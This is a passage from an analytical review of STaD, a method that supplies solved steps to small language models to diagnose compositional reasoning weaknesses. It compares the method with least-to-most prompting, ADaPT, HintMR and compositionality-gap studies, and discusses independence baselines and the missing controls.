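A tester could avoid the first-step effect by supplying steps in any combination. In the house question, the total spending, the increase in value and the new value can each be supplied or left out before the last step, which gives 2³ = 8 versions. STaD uses four of them. One version it omits states the increase of $120,000 but leaves the target to add up the purchase price and the repairs. If the target succeeds on this version, it needed help with the increase but not with the addition. STaD would still give it a k of 2 and put both skills in the set.

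The tester would then record every smallest sufficient subset, meaning a group of steps that is enough for success and contains no smaller group that is also enough. A question may have more than one. Suppose a target fails the original house question but succeeds when given either the total spending or the increase in value. It can then do each step in the context of this question, but not the whole sequence. That would be much better evidence of a problem with combining steps than the cumulative design can provide. STaD's formula ignores everything after the first success, so it would give this target a k of 1, with addition as its only bottleneck.

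The number of versions in this design doubles with every additional step, so a question with six sub-tasks needs 32 versions, including the original, while STaD needs six. A compromise would be to add to STaD only the versions that supply a single step, which would at most double the number it needs.

The other drawback is that in many problems each step uses the result of the one before. Once the egg problem states that nine eggs remain, the target no longer needs to know how many Janet uses. The smallest sufficient subset for the imagined target is therefore the subtraction alone, which correctly leaves addition out. But the target never has to add, so its success doesn't show that it can add. To test that, the tester would have to ask separately how many eggs Janet uses.

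### Mean k for a skill combination

A k of 2 is a lot of help for a question with three steps and less for a question with six. An and colleagues therefore group questions that require the same skills in the same order, and average k within each group. The three largest groups in ToT Arithmetic all have five steps, so the target can receive at most four levels of help:

- **Scheduling** (65 questions): overlap, overlap, slot counting, slot counting, JSON.
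- **Durations** (61 questions): unit conversion, duration arithmetic, duration arithmetic, unit conversion, JSON.
- **Midnight** (41 questions): unit conversion, handling times that cross midnight, duration arithmetic, unit conversion, JSON.

Each cell in the table gives the mean k, then the percentage of questions the target solved alone, then the percentage that were intractable.

| Target | Scheduling | Durations | Midnight |
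|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 3.02 / 6.15 / 23.07 | 1.90 / 45.90 / 1.63 | 2.32 / 4.87 / 4.87 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.51 / 6.15 / 4.61 | 1.45 / 67.21 / 0 | 2.18 / 34.14 / 0 |
| Llama 3B | 3.06 / 3.07 / 21.53 | 3.68 / 9.83 / 59.01 | 3.85 / 0 / 31.70 |
| Llama 8B | 2.69 / 10.76 / 7.69 | 3.44 / 13.11 / 27.86 | 3.60 / 0 / 19.51 |
| Granite 2B | 2.93 / 1.53 / 24.61 | 3.19 / 9.83 / 31.14 | 3.82 / 2.43 / 29.26 |
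| Granite 8B | 2.79 / 10.76 / 7.69 | 1.97 / 21.31 / 0 | 2.48 / 9.75 / 4.87 |

No model solved more than 11% of the scheduling questions unaided. The models differed widely on the duration questions, where Qwen 7B solved two thirds unaided, while Llama 3B failed most of them even with four steps supplied.

The mean k is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that the target solved alone. An and colleagues don't state this, but it follows from their numbers. Qwen 7B solved 41 of the 61 duration questions unaided, so k was 0 for those. Even if it had needed all four levels of help on the other 20, the average over all 61 would be 80/61, or about 1.31. The reported mean is 1.45, so it must exclude the zeros, and including them would lower it to about 0.48.

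The mean also leaves out the intractable questions. In one GSM8K group, Qwen 3B solved 14 questions alone and failed the fifteenth at every level of help, and its mean k appears as 0.00. The mean k therefore averages only the questions a model failed alone but solved with help, and these differ between models.

A better model can therefore have a worse mean. On the duration questions, Llama 8B solved eight alone and 17 were intractable for it, while Granite 2B solved six alone and 19 were intractable. Llama 8B did better on both counts, but its mean k is higher, at 3.44 against 3.19. Counting each question solved alone as 0 and each intractable one as 5, one more than the maximum k, makes the averages nearly the same, at 3.43 for Llama 8B and 3.44 for Granite 2B. Anyone who uses these results has to read the mean together with the two counts.

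### When only the formatting remains

All three combinations end with JSON formatting, so at level 4 the question should already contain the answer. This changes how to interpret both the high mean scores and the intractable questions.

Llama 3B failed 28 of the 41 midnight questions on its own but answered them correctly with help, and the mean level of help it needed (k) was 3.85. For the mean to be that high, at least 24 of the 28 must have needed level 4. The same reasoning gives at least 20 of 33 for Llama 8B and at least 23 of 28 for Granite 2B. An and colleagues describe questions that a model answers only with help as learnable, but in these level 4 cases the help apparently included the answer.

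Llama 3B failed 36 of the 61 duration questions at every level, including the one that left only the formatting to do. An and colleagues suggest that such intractable questions may involve deeper trouble with understanding a question, planning a solution or combining intermediate results. None of these convincingly explains a failure to copy a stated answer. More likely, the model produced faulty JSON or the rewritten question confused it. The judge's instructions may also contribute. They tell it to ignore differences in format but to mark a missing answer as wrong, so a correct number could score 0 if the software failed to extract it from broken JSON. Reading the 36 final answers would quickly show why they were marked wrong.

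The simplest remedy would be to treat formatting as part of the instructions and stop the help before the last real calculation. Level 3 would then be the maximum for these groups, and success with help would always require some reasoning about time.

### Equal scores with different profiles

The strongest reason to use a probe like this is that it might distinguish models with similar benchmark scores. An and colleagues give the example of Qwen 3B and Granite 8B, which scored 31.84% and 32.46% on ToT Arithmetic. Of the scheduling questions, 15 (23.07%) were intractable for Qwen 3B but only five (7.69%) for Granite 8B. The mean k was 3.02 for Qwen 3B and 2.79 for Granite 8B.

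The two models seem to differ, but this example doesn't show that Qwen 3B is worse at scheduling. The gap may be in formatting, because a scheduling question counts as intractable if the target failed it when only the JSON remained. Their unaided results on these questions were close. Qwen 3B answered four correctly and Granite 8B answered seven.

The duration questions provide a better example. Qwen 3B solved 28 of the 61 unaided, and Granite 8B solved 13. Since their total scores are nearly equal, Granite 8B must have done better on other questions. A developer who wanted to improve both models would have good reason to give Granite 8B more training on durations. However, this comparison uses only unaided answers, so finding the difference required sorting the questions by skill combination but not scaffolding.

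Another pair is Llama 3B and Granite 2B, which scored 19.2% and 18.16%. An and colleagues write that Llama 3B tends to need help with single skills, such as parsing and calendar arithmetic, whereas Granite 2B has trouble when questions combine skills. Their counts don't support this general contrast, because single skills make up about a third of the listed bottlenecks for both models. The counts support only half of their examples. Llama 3B did need help with parsing alone more often (42 questions against 30), and Granite 2B more often needed help with unit conversion together with duration arithmetic (54 against 36). But calendar arithmetic alone was a more frequent bottleneck for Granite 2B (34 against 28), and the combination of relative dates, calendar arithmetic and date formats, which they cite for Granite 2B, was more frequent for Llama 3B (nine against four).

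These profiles also describe models that are small and old by late 2026. The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024 and the Granite models from 2025. Newer models may have different weaknesses or none of these. Testing a stronger model with this method would require harder questions and a teacher that can solve them reliably.

The results for skill combinations come mainly from ToT Arithmetic, whose questions follow a limited number of patterns. The three combinations in the table cover only 167 of its 1,448 questions. An and colleagues found too few questions with identical combinations in GSM8K and Math-Hard for a comparable analysis. The groups they list for those benchmarks contain 9 to 15 questions each, so a single answer can change a percentage by up to 11 points.

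## The same decomposition used to raise scores

Before STaD, researchers from 2022 onwards were already splitting questions into steps and giving language models the solved ones to get more correct answers. An and colleagues cite several of these methods and distinguish their own by its diagnostic purpose. Purpose alone doesn't change what a result means, so the contrast is real only if researchers do something different or can draw different conclusions.

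### Splitting questions to get more of them right

Most of these methods date from 2022 and 2023, when researchers guided models largely by putting worked examples in the prompt. The usual baseline was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include written-out reasoning for the model to imitate. Many current models reason this way without examples, so the scores below don't represent current performance.

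In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) added a planning stage. In the example from their prompt, Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the question is how many they have together. The model first lists two sub-questions, how many apples Anna has and how many they have together. It then answers them in order, using each answer in the next step, and finds that Anna has seven apples and that they have 12 together.

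On GSM8K, least-to-most prompting raised the accuracy of an early OpenAI model only from 60.87% to 62.39%. Problems with at least five steps benefited most, with accuracy rising from 39.07% to 45.23%, but accuracy on two-step problems fell by two points. On SCAN, where the model has to turn commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 99.7%.

In least-to-most prompting, the model lists its sub-questions before it has answered any. *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) has it write each one after the previous one is answered. To find out who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of an American football game, the model writes three questions in turn: what were all the field goals in that half (12, 42 and 33 yards), which was the longest, and who kicked the 42-yard one. It couldn't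 have written the third question in advance, because that question includes the answer to the second.

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives each kind of sub-task its own handler. To join the first letters of "Jack Ryan", one handler splits the name into words, another picks out the first letters, and a third joins them into "J R". A handler can be a language model with a specialised prompt or a program such as a search engine. If one handler works badly, developers can repair or replace it without changing the others.

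Another question from Khot and colleagues is which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was made in. With self-ask, a method that Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model first writes and answers a question about which company made the roller coaster (Mack Rides), then one about where that company comes from (Germany), and only then answers the original question. *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition* (2023) describes a similar loop for questions about images, in which the model also determines when to stop generating questions.

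All four methods split a question whether or not the model needs it. *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) splits a task only after the model fails at it. In one test, a model has to put a clean mug on a desk in a simulated household. It tries the whole task first. If it reports failure, a planner model breaks the task into a few sub-tasks, one of which is to find a mug. If the model fails at that too, the planner breaks it down again, into looking on the countertop and, if the mug isn't there, looking in the cabinet. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, ADaPT raised the success rate on these household tasks from 43.3% to 71.6%.

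### A hint writer for a small model

More recently, *HintMR* (Hossain, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) paired a small model that solves mathematics problems with another small model that writes hints for it. The solver extends its partial solution after each hint. The hint writer was trained on examples generated by GPT-5.2, a much larger model.

Without hints, one solver with seven billion parameters answered six of 29 problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. It answered ten with the small model's hints and 20 with hints from GPT-5.2.

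The two gains mean different things because GPT-5.2 wrote its hints with each problem's solution in view, while the small hint writer had only the problem and the solver's work so far. People then checked and rewrote GPT-5.2's hints, which weren't allowed to reveal the final answer but numbered about 12 per problem. Someone facing a new problem has no solution from which to write such hints. The score of 10 out of 29 therefore shows what the two small models can achieve together, while the score of 20 shows what the solver can do with hints based on a known solution.

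Although their paper is about raising scores, Hossain and colleagues draw a diagnostic conclusion from the result with GPT-5.2's hints, which they take as a sign of "latent reasoning potential" in the solver.

Hints sometimes lowered scores. Before training, the hint writer reduced another solver's score on a set of olympiad-style problems from 35 out of 75 to 27. Hossain and colleagues write that the trained version never reduced performance on AIME 2025. But when the trained hint writer also acted as the solver, its average accuracy over eight runs fell from 9.17% without hints to zero with them.

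### One question through both procedures

A GSM8K question shows how close the two uses are. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take before he has 60? Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. A small model might overlook the difference in units, subtract two from 20, and answer three hours and 20 minutes.

A developer now tries least-to-most prompting. The model generates the subquestion of how many snowballs melt in an hour and answers eight. It then calculates a net gain of 12 snowballs an hour and a total time of five hours, which the developer counts as one more correct answer.

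A tester using STaD has the teacher model solve the first step, so the question now states that eight snowballs melt every hour. The target model then answers five hours. The tester records a minimum scaffolding level (k) of 1 and adds rate conversion to the bottleneck set. In both cases the model got the question right once the hidden step was explicit, which the developer counts as a success and the tester counts as evidence of a weakness.

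The developer's run also shows that the model can convert the rate, because it worked out the eight itself. It had only failed to identify the conversion as a necessary step. The tester's run can't show this, because STaD supplies the sub-question and its answer together, so a model that can't convert rates at all would also get a k of 1. An and colleagues do test sub-tasks in isolation, but they report the results as averages for each skill. Listing the steps in the question without solving them would directly distinguish an inability to convert rates from a failure to identify that step.

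The table sets out the main differences.

| | Methods for raising scores | STaD |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the decomposition? | Usually the model that answers, following examples; in ADaPT, a planner; in HintMR, a hint writer | A larger teacher model |
| Who solves the steps? | The model, sometimes with tools | The teacher solves the first ones and the target the rest |
| What is the correct answer for? | Marking the final result | Marking, choosing which questions to keep, and finding the level of help that was enough |
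| Is the help available in real use? | Yes, except for GPT-5.2's hints in HintMR | No |
| What stays fixed? | The benchmark; the method around the model changes | The target and the decomposition; the amount of help changes |
| Which number do researchers report? | Accuracy or success rate | k, and counts of bottleneck sets |
| What does a rise in accuracy mean? | The model and the method together solve more problems | The supplied steps were enough to fix some failures |

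STaD's help is marked "No" because An and colleagues count a question as solved with help if the target gets any of the variations right. Without the correct answer, a user would have several different results and no way to tell which to trust. The teacher works out the intermediate answers itself, so a company could in principle let it help a smaller model, but one that already runs the teacher would do better to let it finish the problem.

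Dua and colleagues point out that the right size for a sub-question depends on the model, since there is no reason to split a question the model can already answer. A method for raising scores should therefore adapt its splits to the model, as ADaPT does. But a probe that compares models should use the same splits for all of them, because otherwise a k of 2 could represent a different amount of work for each model.

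### Support that stays

The performance methods aren't scaffolding by Pea's criterion, which is that scaffolding is meant to be withdrawn. A developer who adopts least-to-most prompting expects to use it on every question, and ADaPT's planner is part of an agent scaffold that stays in place as long as the system runs. Zhou and colleagues took the name "least-to-most" from educational psychology, where it refers to a series of prompts that helps a student learn a new skill. Their model learns nothing lasting from the prompts, so it needs them again for the next question.

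Pea's view of person and tool as joint performers also suggests crediting ADaPT's higher scores to the executor and planner together. The gain is real because anyone who uses the system gets both. A tester can still measure the model's unaided performance by removing the prompt and running the model again.

For STaD, the distinction explains why a score with scaffolding shouldn't count as the target model's own, but it doesn't show that comparing scores with and without scaffolding identifies the right weakness.

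### What the performance studies reveal about weaknesses

Several of the papers that aim to raise scores also contain good diagnostic evidence, some of it better controlled than STaD's. In the paper that introduced self-ask, Press and colleagues also found that GPT-3 models often failed two-step questions even when they could answer both steps separately (recounted in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, 2025). They called this shortfall the compositionality gap.

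ADaPT records where a model got stuck, because the planner splits exactly the sub-task that failed. This locates the failure more precisely than STaD does, since STaD's help always begins with the first step. Prasad and colleagues also measured how many levels of attempts ADaPT needed, counting the first unsplit attempt as one level. In a crafting game based on Minecraft, where players must make some ingredients before the final item, successful runs needed an average of 1.9 levels for recipes two levels deep and 2.8 for recipes three levels deep.

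This number resembles k, and like the mean k it leaves out tasks the model never completed. But ADaPT doesn't supply any results, so its depth measures how small the pieces must be before the model can handle them, whereas k measures how much of the solution has to be provided. ADaPT also relies on the model to report its own failures. If the model wrongly reports success, ADaPT doesn't call the planner, and the splits don't reveal the weakness.

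When Zhou and colleagues wrote the decompositions by hand, the model could eventually solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed with least-to-most prompting. This suggests that its main difficulty was planning the steps, not carrying them out. This is the comparison needed in the snowball example, but Zhou and colleagues give no count and don't describe how many decompositions they tried. That matters because someone who knows the answer can keep rewording the steps until the model succeeds.

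Dua and colleagues ran a cleaner test by swapping parts of their system. One part wrote the sub-questions and another answered them. Each part was either a model that learned from examples in its prompt or a model with additional training. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

| | Answerer with prompt examples | Answerer with additional training |
|---|---|---|
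| **Question writer with prompt examples** | 30.8 | 40.3 |
| **Question writer with additional training** | 31.4 | 51.3 |

A better question writer added only 0.6 points with the weaker answerer but 11 with the stronger one. Answering was therefore the tighter bottleneck, and the value of good sub-questions depended on whether the model could answer them. STaD gives help cumulatively, so it can't show an interaction this clearly. However, the question-writer experiment varied two parts of a system, not skills such as calendar arithmetic.

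Khot and colleagues found that many apparent failures in arithmetic were failures to find the answer in the model's text. The standard way to mark a chain-of-thought answer was to look for the number after the words "answer is", which failed whenever the model phrased its conclusion differently. When they added a handler that read the reasoning and extracted the answer, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 36% to 50.6%. This makes it more plausible that some of STaD's intractable questions, which the target failed with only the JSON formatting left to do, reflect a similar problem.

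The performance studies also test whether their gains came simply from giving the model more attempts. Prasad and colleagues let the unaided model retry the household tasks and kept its best attempts. Its success rate rose from 43.3% to 47.8%, far short of ADaPT's 71.6%. Hossain and colleagues had their solver attempt each AIME 2024 problem eight times and took the most common answer, but it solved only six. An and colleagues didn't run this check, although each of STaD's variations gives the target another attempt.

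### The study that STaD's decomposition came from

An and colleagues adapted their decomposition from a diagnostic study, Laban and Hayashi's *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), which tested how well models cope when users reveal what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi split the snowball question into five pieces, including the question of how long Jay needs, his rate of 20 snowballs an hour, and the melting. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% in conversation.

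These pieces divide the information in a question, while STaD's sub-tasks divide the reasoning. Laban and Hayashi never gave the model a solved step, so their version makes the question harder. But they included the kind of control that STaD lacks, a rewording that leaves the problem unchanged. They also gave the models all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. If a model answers correctly from both the original question and the list but fails in conversation, the rewording didn't cause the failure.

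They also checked the pieces more closely than An and colleagues, who relied on automatic checks for their much larger dataset. A language model proposed the splits, and the researchers reviewed and edited them, which took one to four hours for each set of 90 to 120 instructions.

Laban and Hayashi then used the same pieces to try to fix the problem, by having the simulated user repeat everything revealed so far at each turn. They had already used the decomposition in the same study to expose the problem and to rule out another explanation for it.

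### Different conclusions need different controls

Whether a study is diagnostic depends mainly on what the researchers infer from the results, not on their intention or the fact that they split the question. But each kind of inference requires different things of the procedure.

Researchers can claim that a system has improved only if the help it receives is still available when nobody knows the answer. HintMR's small hint-writing model meets this condition, but GPT-5.2's hints and STaD's solved steps don't, so the higher scores they produce are evidence only about the model that received the help.

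To claim they have found a weakness, researchers have to compare a model's performance on the same questions with and without a specific piece of help, and show that neither new wording nor extra attempts explain the difference. STaD makes this comparison but only partly rules out those two explanations.

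## Telling a failed combination from an ordinary error

Researchers who have ruled out new wording and extra attempts as explanations for the improvement still have to work out why the model failed at first. In the egg problem, the imagined model fails when the question gives only the seven eggs Janet uses, and succeeds when the question also gives the nine that remain. The model may be bad at subtraction. It may subtract and multiply well separately but fail when a question requires both. Or it may be able to do the whole problem and have slipped by chance.

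Only the second is a compositional skill gap. To tell the three apart, a tester has to try each skill alone and both together, several times each:

| Explanation | Subtraction alone | Multiplication alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing skill | Low | High | Low |
| Failed combination | High | High | Well below what the separate scores predict |
| Chance error | High | High | About what the separate scores predict |

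The last column depends on the independence baseline, which is the success rate we would expect if each step succeeded or failed regardless of the others.

### What unrelated errors produce

Suppose a question has three steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time. No step affects any other, and each version of the question is a fresh attempt. STaD's procedure would then give these results:

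- **Solved alone (k = 0):** the model needs all three steps, so it succeeds on 0.8³ = 51.2% of questions.
- **k = 1:** the model fails the original (48.8%) and then gets the two remaining steps right (0.8² = 64%), which gives 31.2%.
- **k = 2:** the model fails the original and the first variation (0.488 × 0.36 = 17.6%) and then gets the last step right (80%), which gives 14.1%.
- **Never solved:** the remaining 3.5%.

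If each of K steps has a success rate of *p*, the share of questions at level *j* is *p*^(K−j) × (1 − *p*^K) × (1 − *p*^(K−1)) × … × (1 − *p*^(K−j+1)). When *j* is 0, the share is *p*^K.

About 45% of the questions therefore show a "bottleneck", although the model is equally good at every skill and no skills interact. If the three steps have different labels, the 14.1% at k = 2 count as failures of a two-skill combination.

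The assumption of fresh attempts is generous to chance. A model may make the same mistake in the same question however the tester words it. At the opposite extreme, every error recurs until the tester supplies that step:

| Outcome | Every attempt is fresh | Errors always recur |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| k = 1 | 31.2% | 12.8% |
| k = 2 | 14.1% | 16.0% |
| Never solved | 3.5% | 20.0% |

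Real models probably fall between the two columns. Even in the second column, 29% of the questions are bottlenecks, and none of these bottlenecks comes from an interaction.

The last row also shows how much a model gains when success on any variation counts. A single attempt with two steps supplied succeeds 80% of the time. If the model gets three fresh attempts, with more help each time, it solves 96.5% of questions at least once, and the additional 16.5 points come from trying more often.

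### Twice the success rate with two skills supplied

Qwen 7B's success rate rose from 22% to 44% when the question supplied slot counting as well as overlap. An and colleagues base their claim about interactions largely on this increase, which they take as a sign that a model may handle each skill independently "yet fail when they must be coordinated".

If the steps succeed or fail independently, the model's success rate on a question is the product of its success rates on the steps it has to do itself. Supplying the slot count removes one factor from that product, so the ratio of the success rates without and with the count, 22/44, is the rate at which the model counts slots correctly. A model that counts slots correctly half the time, whatever else the question contains, would therefore show the same doubling.

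To show an interaction, An and colleagues would need evidence that Qwen 7B counts slots correctly much more than half the time when that is its only task. In their test of isolated skills, it scores 29% on counting slots and only 18% on finding overlaps. On these figures, the model handles neither skill well alone, and it counts slots better within the full question than in isolation. The comparison is rough because they don't state which questions the 22% and 44% cover, but it doesn't support the idea that the skills fail only in combination.

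### Do the isolated scores measure the skills?

An and colleagues write that isolated tests "systematically" overestimate what models can do when they have to combine skills. The independence baseline makes it possible to check this against their results. Multiplying a model's isolated scores for the five steps of ToT Arithmetic's duration questions gives a prediction for the whole question:

| Target | Predicted from isolated scores | Solved alone |
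|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 4.2% | 45.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 17.3% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3B | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 8B | 1.9% | 13.1% |
| Granite 2B | 2.2% | 9.8% |
| Granite 8B | 11.3% | 21.3% |

All six models scored about two to 13 times as high on the whole question as the product of their scores on the parts. If combining skills were the main difficulty, they should have scored below that product.

Part of the discrepancy may come from multiplying averages. Suppose a model gets every step right in half the questions and 60% of the steps right in the other half. Its average per step is 80%, and multiplying that over three steps predicts that it solves 51.2% of the questions. It solves 60.8%, because its errors cluster in the hard questions. But clustering alone is an unlikely explanation for Qwen 7B's result. Its isolated scores on these skills are 70% or 71%, so nearly all its errors would have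 to fall on the same questions for it to solve 67% of the questions. The duration questions may also be easier than other questions with the same labels.

The GSM8K results are clearer evidence that the isolated test is flawed. The six models score between 0.11 and 0.29 on "extracting quantitative data from text", yet they solve 78% to 94% of the benchmark's word problems. Not every question has a step with this label, but one group of ten questions requires extraction, proportional reasoning and quantity tracking. Five of the six models solved all ten unaided and Granite 8B solved nine, which they couldn't have done if they could extract the numbers from only a fifth of word problems.

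The low scores probably reflect the format of the test. An and colleagues print their prompts for building and judging the questions, but none for testing sub-tasks in isolation. One sub-task is to determine how many eggs the ducks lay each day, which nobody could answer without the original text. Even if the models saw that text, they might have listed the quantities differently from the teacher, and the teacher's intermediate answers are the only available key.

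They add to the confusion by writing that Qwen 3B handles extraction "reliably" while Granite 2B struggles with it. Qwen 3B's score is 0.25, and it needed help with extraction alone on more questions than Granite 2B did (22 against 18). Finding a failed combination still requires an isolated test, but the test must contain everything the model needs for the step and accept every correct answer.

### Chained school problems

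Press and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they measured the compositionality gap in GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. The gap did not shrink as the models grew larger.

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, moved the comparison to school mathematics. They joined pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first, called X, is a number in the second. In their example, the first problem has 27 unicorns. A third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of those are female, so X, the number of female Highland unicorns, is six. In the second problem, Zack's locker is half as big as Timothy's, and Peter's is a quarter as big as Zack's. Peter's locker is X cubic inches, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

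Hosseini and colleagues tested each model on 1,200 first problems, 1,200 second problems with the value of X filled in, and the 1,200 pairs. They define the reasoning gap as

Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the accuracies on the separate problems and S_comp is the accuracy on the pairs. The product is the independence baseline. A model that solves 90% of each set should solve 81% of the pairs, so if it solves only 70%, Δ is −11 points. Multiplying averages is safer here than in STaD because the two halves come from different problems, so a confusing text in one is unlikely to coincide with a confusing text in the other.

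Most models fell below the baseline. In four model families, the cheaper model scored about the same as the expensive one on GSM8K, or slightly lower, but its gap was two to 12 times as large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved over 80% of a set of competition problems but under 60% of these pairs. Training can also widen the gap. When Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions, its GSM8K accuracy kept rising up to 400 steps, but its accuracy on the pairs was lower at 400 steps than at 100.

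Their follow-up tests narrow down the cause. Models did about as well on the second problems with altered numbers as on the originals, so memorized answers don't explain the gap. Some models did worse on the first problem just because a second one followed it, and overlooked words such as "each" or "per month". Putting an unrelated problem first barely hurt performance on the second. But when the second problem depended on X, models often got it wrong even after calculating X correctly. This is much better evidence of a failed combination than a model improving when given two steps, because the models were also tested on each problem alone and on both side by side, as controls.

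### A choice followed by a sum

Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, tested both parts of the same question, so they didn't have to rely on a product of averages. Each question requires a commonsense choice and then one arithmetic operation. In one, the reader has a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and must store the electrical items in a weatherproof cabinet. The reader has to work out that five items go in the cabinet.

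The first sub-question omits the quantities and asks which items go in the cabinet. The second keeps the quantities and names the electrical items, leaving only the addition. In STaD's terms, the second is the variation for j = 1. AgentCoMa also tests the first step separately, which STaD's cumulative help doesn't include.

Across 61 models with 1.5 to 141 billion parameters, median accuracy was above 85% on each step. The models got both steps right separately in nearly 75% of cases, but median accuracy on the whole question was only 42%. The table compares three of the models with the people Alazraki and colleagues recruited.

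| | Choice alone | Arithmetic alone | Both correct separately | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 83.9% | 68.3% | 33.3% |
| QVQ 72B | 93.9% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| People | 84.4% | 89.4% | 78.9% | 82.8% |

When Llama 3.1 8B is tested on the two steps separately, its accuracies multiply to 68.0%, almost exactly the share of questions on which it got both steps right. Its errors on the two steps therefore seem independent, but its accuracy on the whole question is less than half of that 68.0%. QVQ 72B, a model trained to reason at length, also has a gap of 31 points between its performance on the separate steps and on the whole question.

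The human results make it unlikely that the whole questions are simply confusing. The 45 participants had at least a high-school education and used neither calculators nor web search. Each answered 12 questions, so there was one answer for each of the 180 whole questions and 360 sub-questions. No one saw both a whole question and its parts, so the 78.9% combines answers from different people and doesn't measure what any one person could do. Still, the participants' performance clearly didn't collapse as the models' did.

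Alazraki and colleagues also checked whether the longer text distracted the models. When they added the irrelevant quantities to the commonsense sub-questions, most models' accuracy fell only moderately, but Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 81.1% to 62.8%. Multiplying 62.8% by the model's arithmetic score gives a new baseline of 52.7%, so distraction could account for about 16 of its 35 missing points. By the same calculation, distraction could account for only two of Llama 3.3 70B's 17 missing points. The smaller model may need practice at ignoring irrelevant numbers as much as practice at combining skills.

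Of the neurons that contributed most to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the whole question, 39% were also among the top contributors for the arithmetic, but only 3% were for the choice. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the model treats the question as pure mathematics. An easier test would be to count how often the model's wrong answer is the total of all the items, which is 18 in the garage example.

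The gap nearly disappears on two older benchmarks that also use two-step questions. Press and colleagues wrote Bamboogle to measure the compositionality gap, and its questions are about facts such as the capital of Africa's second largest country. Llama 3.1 8B got both steps right separately on 55.2% of the questions and answered 55.2% of the whole questions correctly. On MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 97.8% and 99.4%. Averaged over 16 models, the gap was about one point or less on both benchmarks, compared with 29 points on AgentCoMa.

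Alazraki and colleagues attribute the difference to mixing two kinds of reasoning. This fits their data, but Hosseini and colleagues found gaps with mathematics alone. MultiArith's problems may be too easy to reveal a gap, whereas each half of a chained GSM8K pair already takes several steps. Either way, a gap on one benchmark is weak evidence about whether the same model will have one on another. The steps in ToT Arithmetic are mostly of one kind, so AgentCoMa's large gap can't replace the evidence missing from STaD.

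### Larger and newer models

Studies also define the gap differently. AgentCoMa uses a difference in percentage points, which for Llama 3.1 8B is 68.3 − 33.3 = 35. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick take the questions where the model got every step right and report the share with a wrong final answer. By that measure, Llama 3.1 8B's gap on AgentCoMa would be at least 51%, because 35 is 51% of 68.3.

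Khandelwal and Pavlick gave models ten examples of a task, such as book titles paired with the author's year of birth, and then a new title. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, with one billion parameters, to 39% for the largest, with 405 billion, but it did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. Reasoning narrowed the gap by different amounts. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31%, compared with 41% for its ordinary counterpart, and OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

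They also looked for the intermediate answer inside Llama 3 3B. When the model correctly translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, they could detect the English opposite partway through the computation. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name. A model may therefore answer in one step a question that the tester expects to take two. This is another reason a model can do better on a whole question than its scores on the parts predict.

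In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected problems that each model had solved in three out of three attempts, then put several into one prompt. A model with an 80% chance of solving a problem will solve it three times in a row 51% of the time, so accuracy on the selected problems would drop somewhat by chance alone. To account for this, they measured accuracy on single problems again in new runs. With ten graduate-level science questions in one prompt, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5, a frontier model, fell by about seven percentage points.

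Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues trace this loss to the models writing less reasoning for each problem as the number of problems grew. At the median rate of decline, a problem in a group of ten gets about 29% of the reasoning it gets alone. Problems that normally take long reasoning were affected most. The problems don't depend on one another, so the loss isn't a failure to pass a result from one step to the next.

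This suggests a fourth explanation for success with two steps supplied. A solved step leaves less work, so a model that limits how much it reasons can devote more reasoning to the remaining steps, even if it already has every skill and can combine them. STaD's six small target models are not reasoning models of this kind, but the explanation would matter to anyone applying the method to current reasoning models.

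Other recent work finds gaps in different material. *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* (2026) tests logic questions in which a model must judge several statements and then choose the option that correctly describes them all. Nearly all of the 408 failures its researchers classified involved combining the judgements, and the model had often judged the individual statements correctly. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports that models failed up to 18% of the two-step questions whose sub-questions they had answered correctly.

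The clearest case is *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), in which researchers trained skills into a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each skill worked 100% of the time alone, so independence predicts 100% for any pair. The median success rate for pairs was 0%, and no pair reached 10%, which accumulated errors in the individual skills can't explain. These narrow, freshly trained skills are very different from calendar arithmetic in a general-purpose model, but the result shows that skills that work perfectly alone can still fail in combination.

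### "Did not" and "cannot"

An and colleagues say the model in the egg example "cannot independently perform" subtraction together with multiplication. A single run shows only that the model failed once, and greedy decoding only makes that result repeatable. To test whether the model is unable to combine the two skills, a tester would need to sample several answers or vary the wording without changing the problem.

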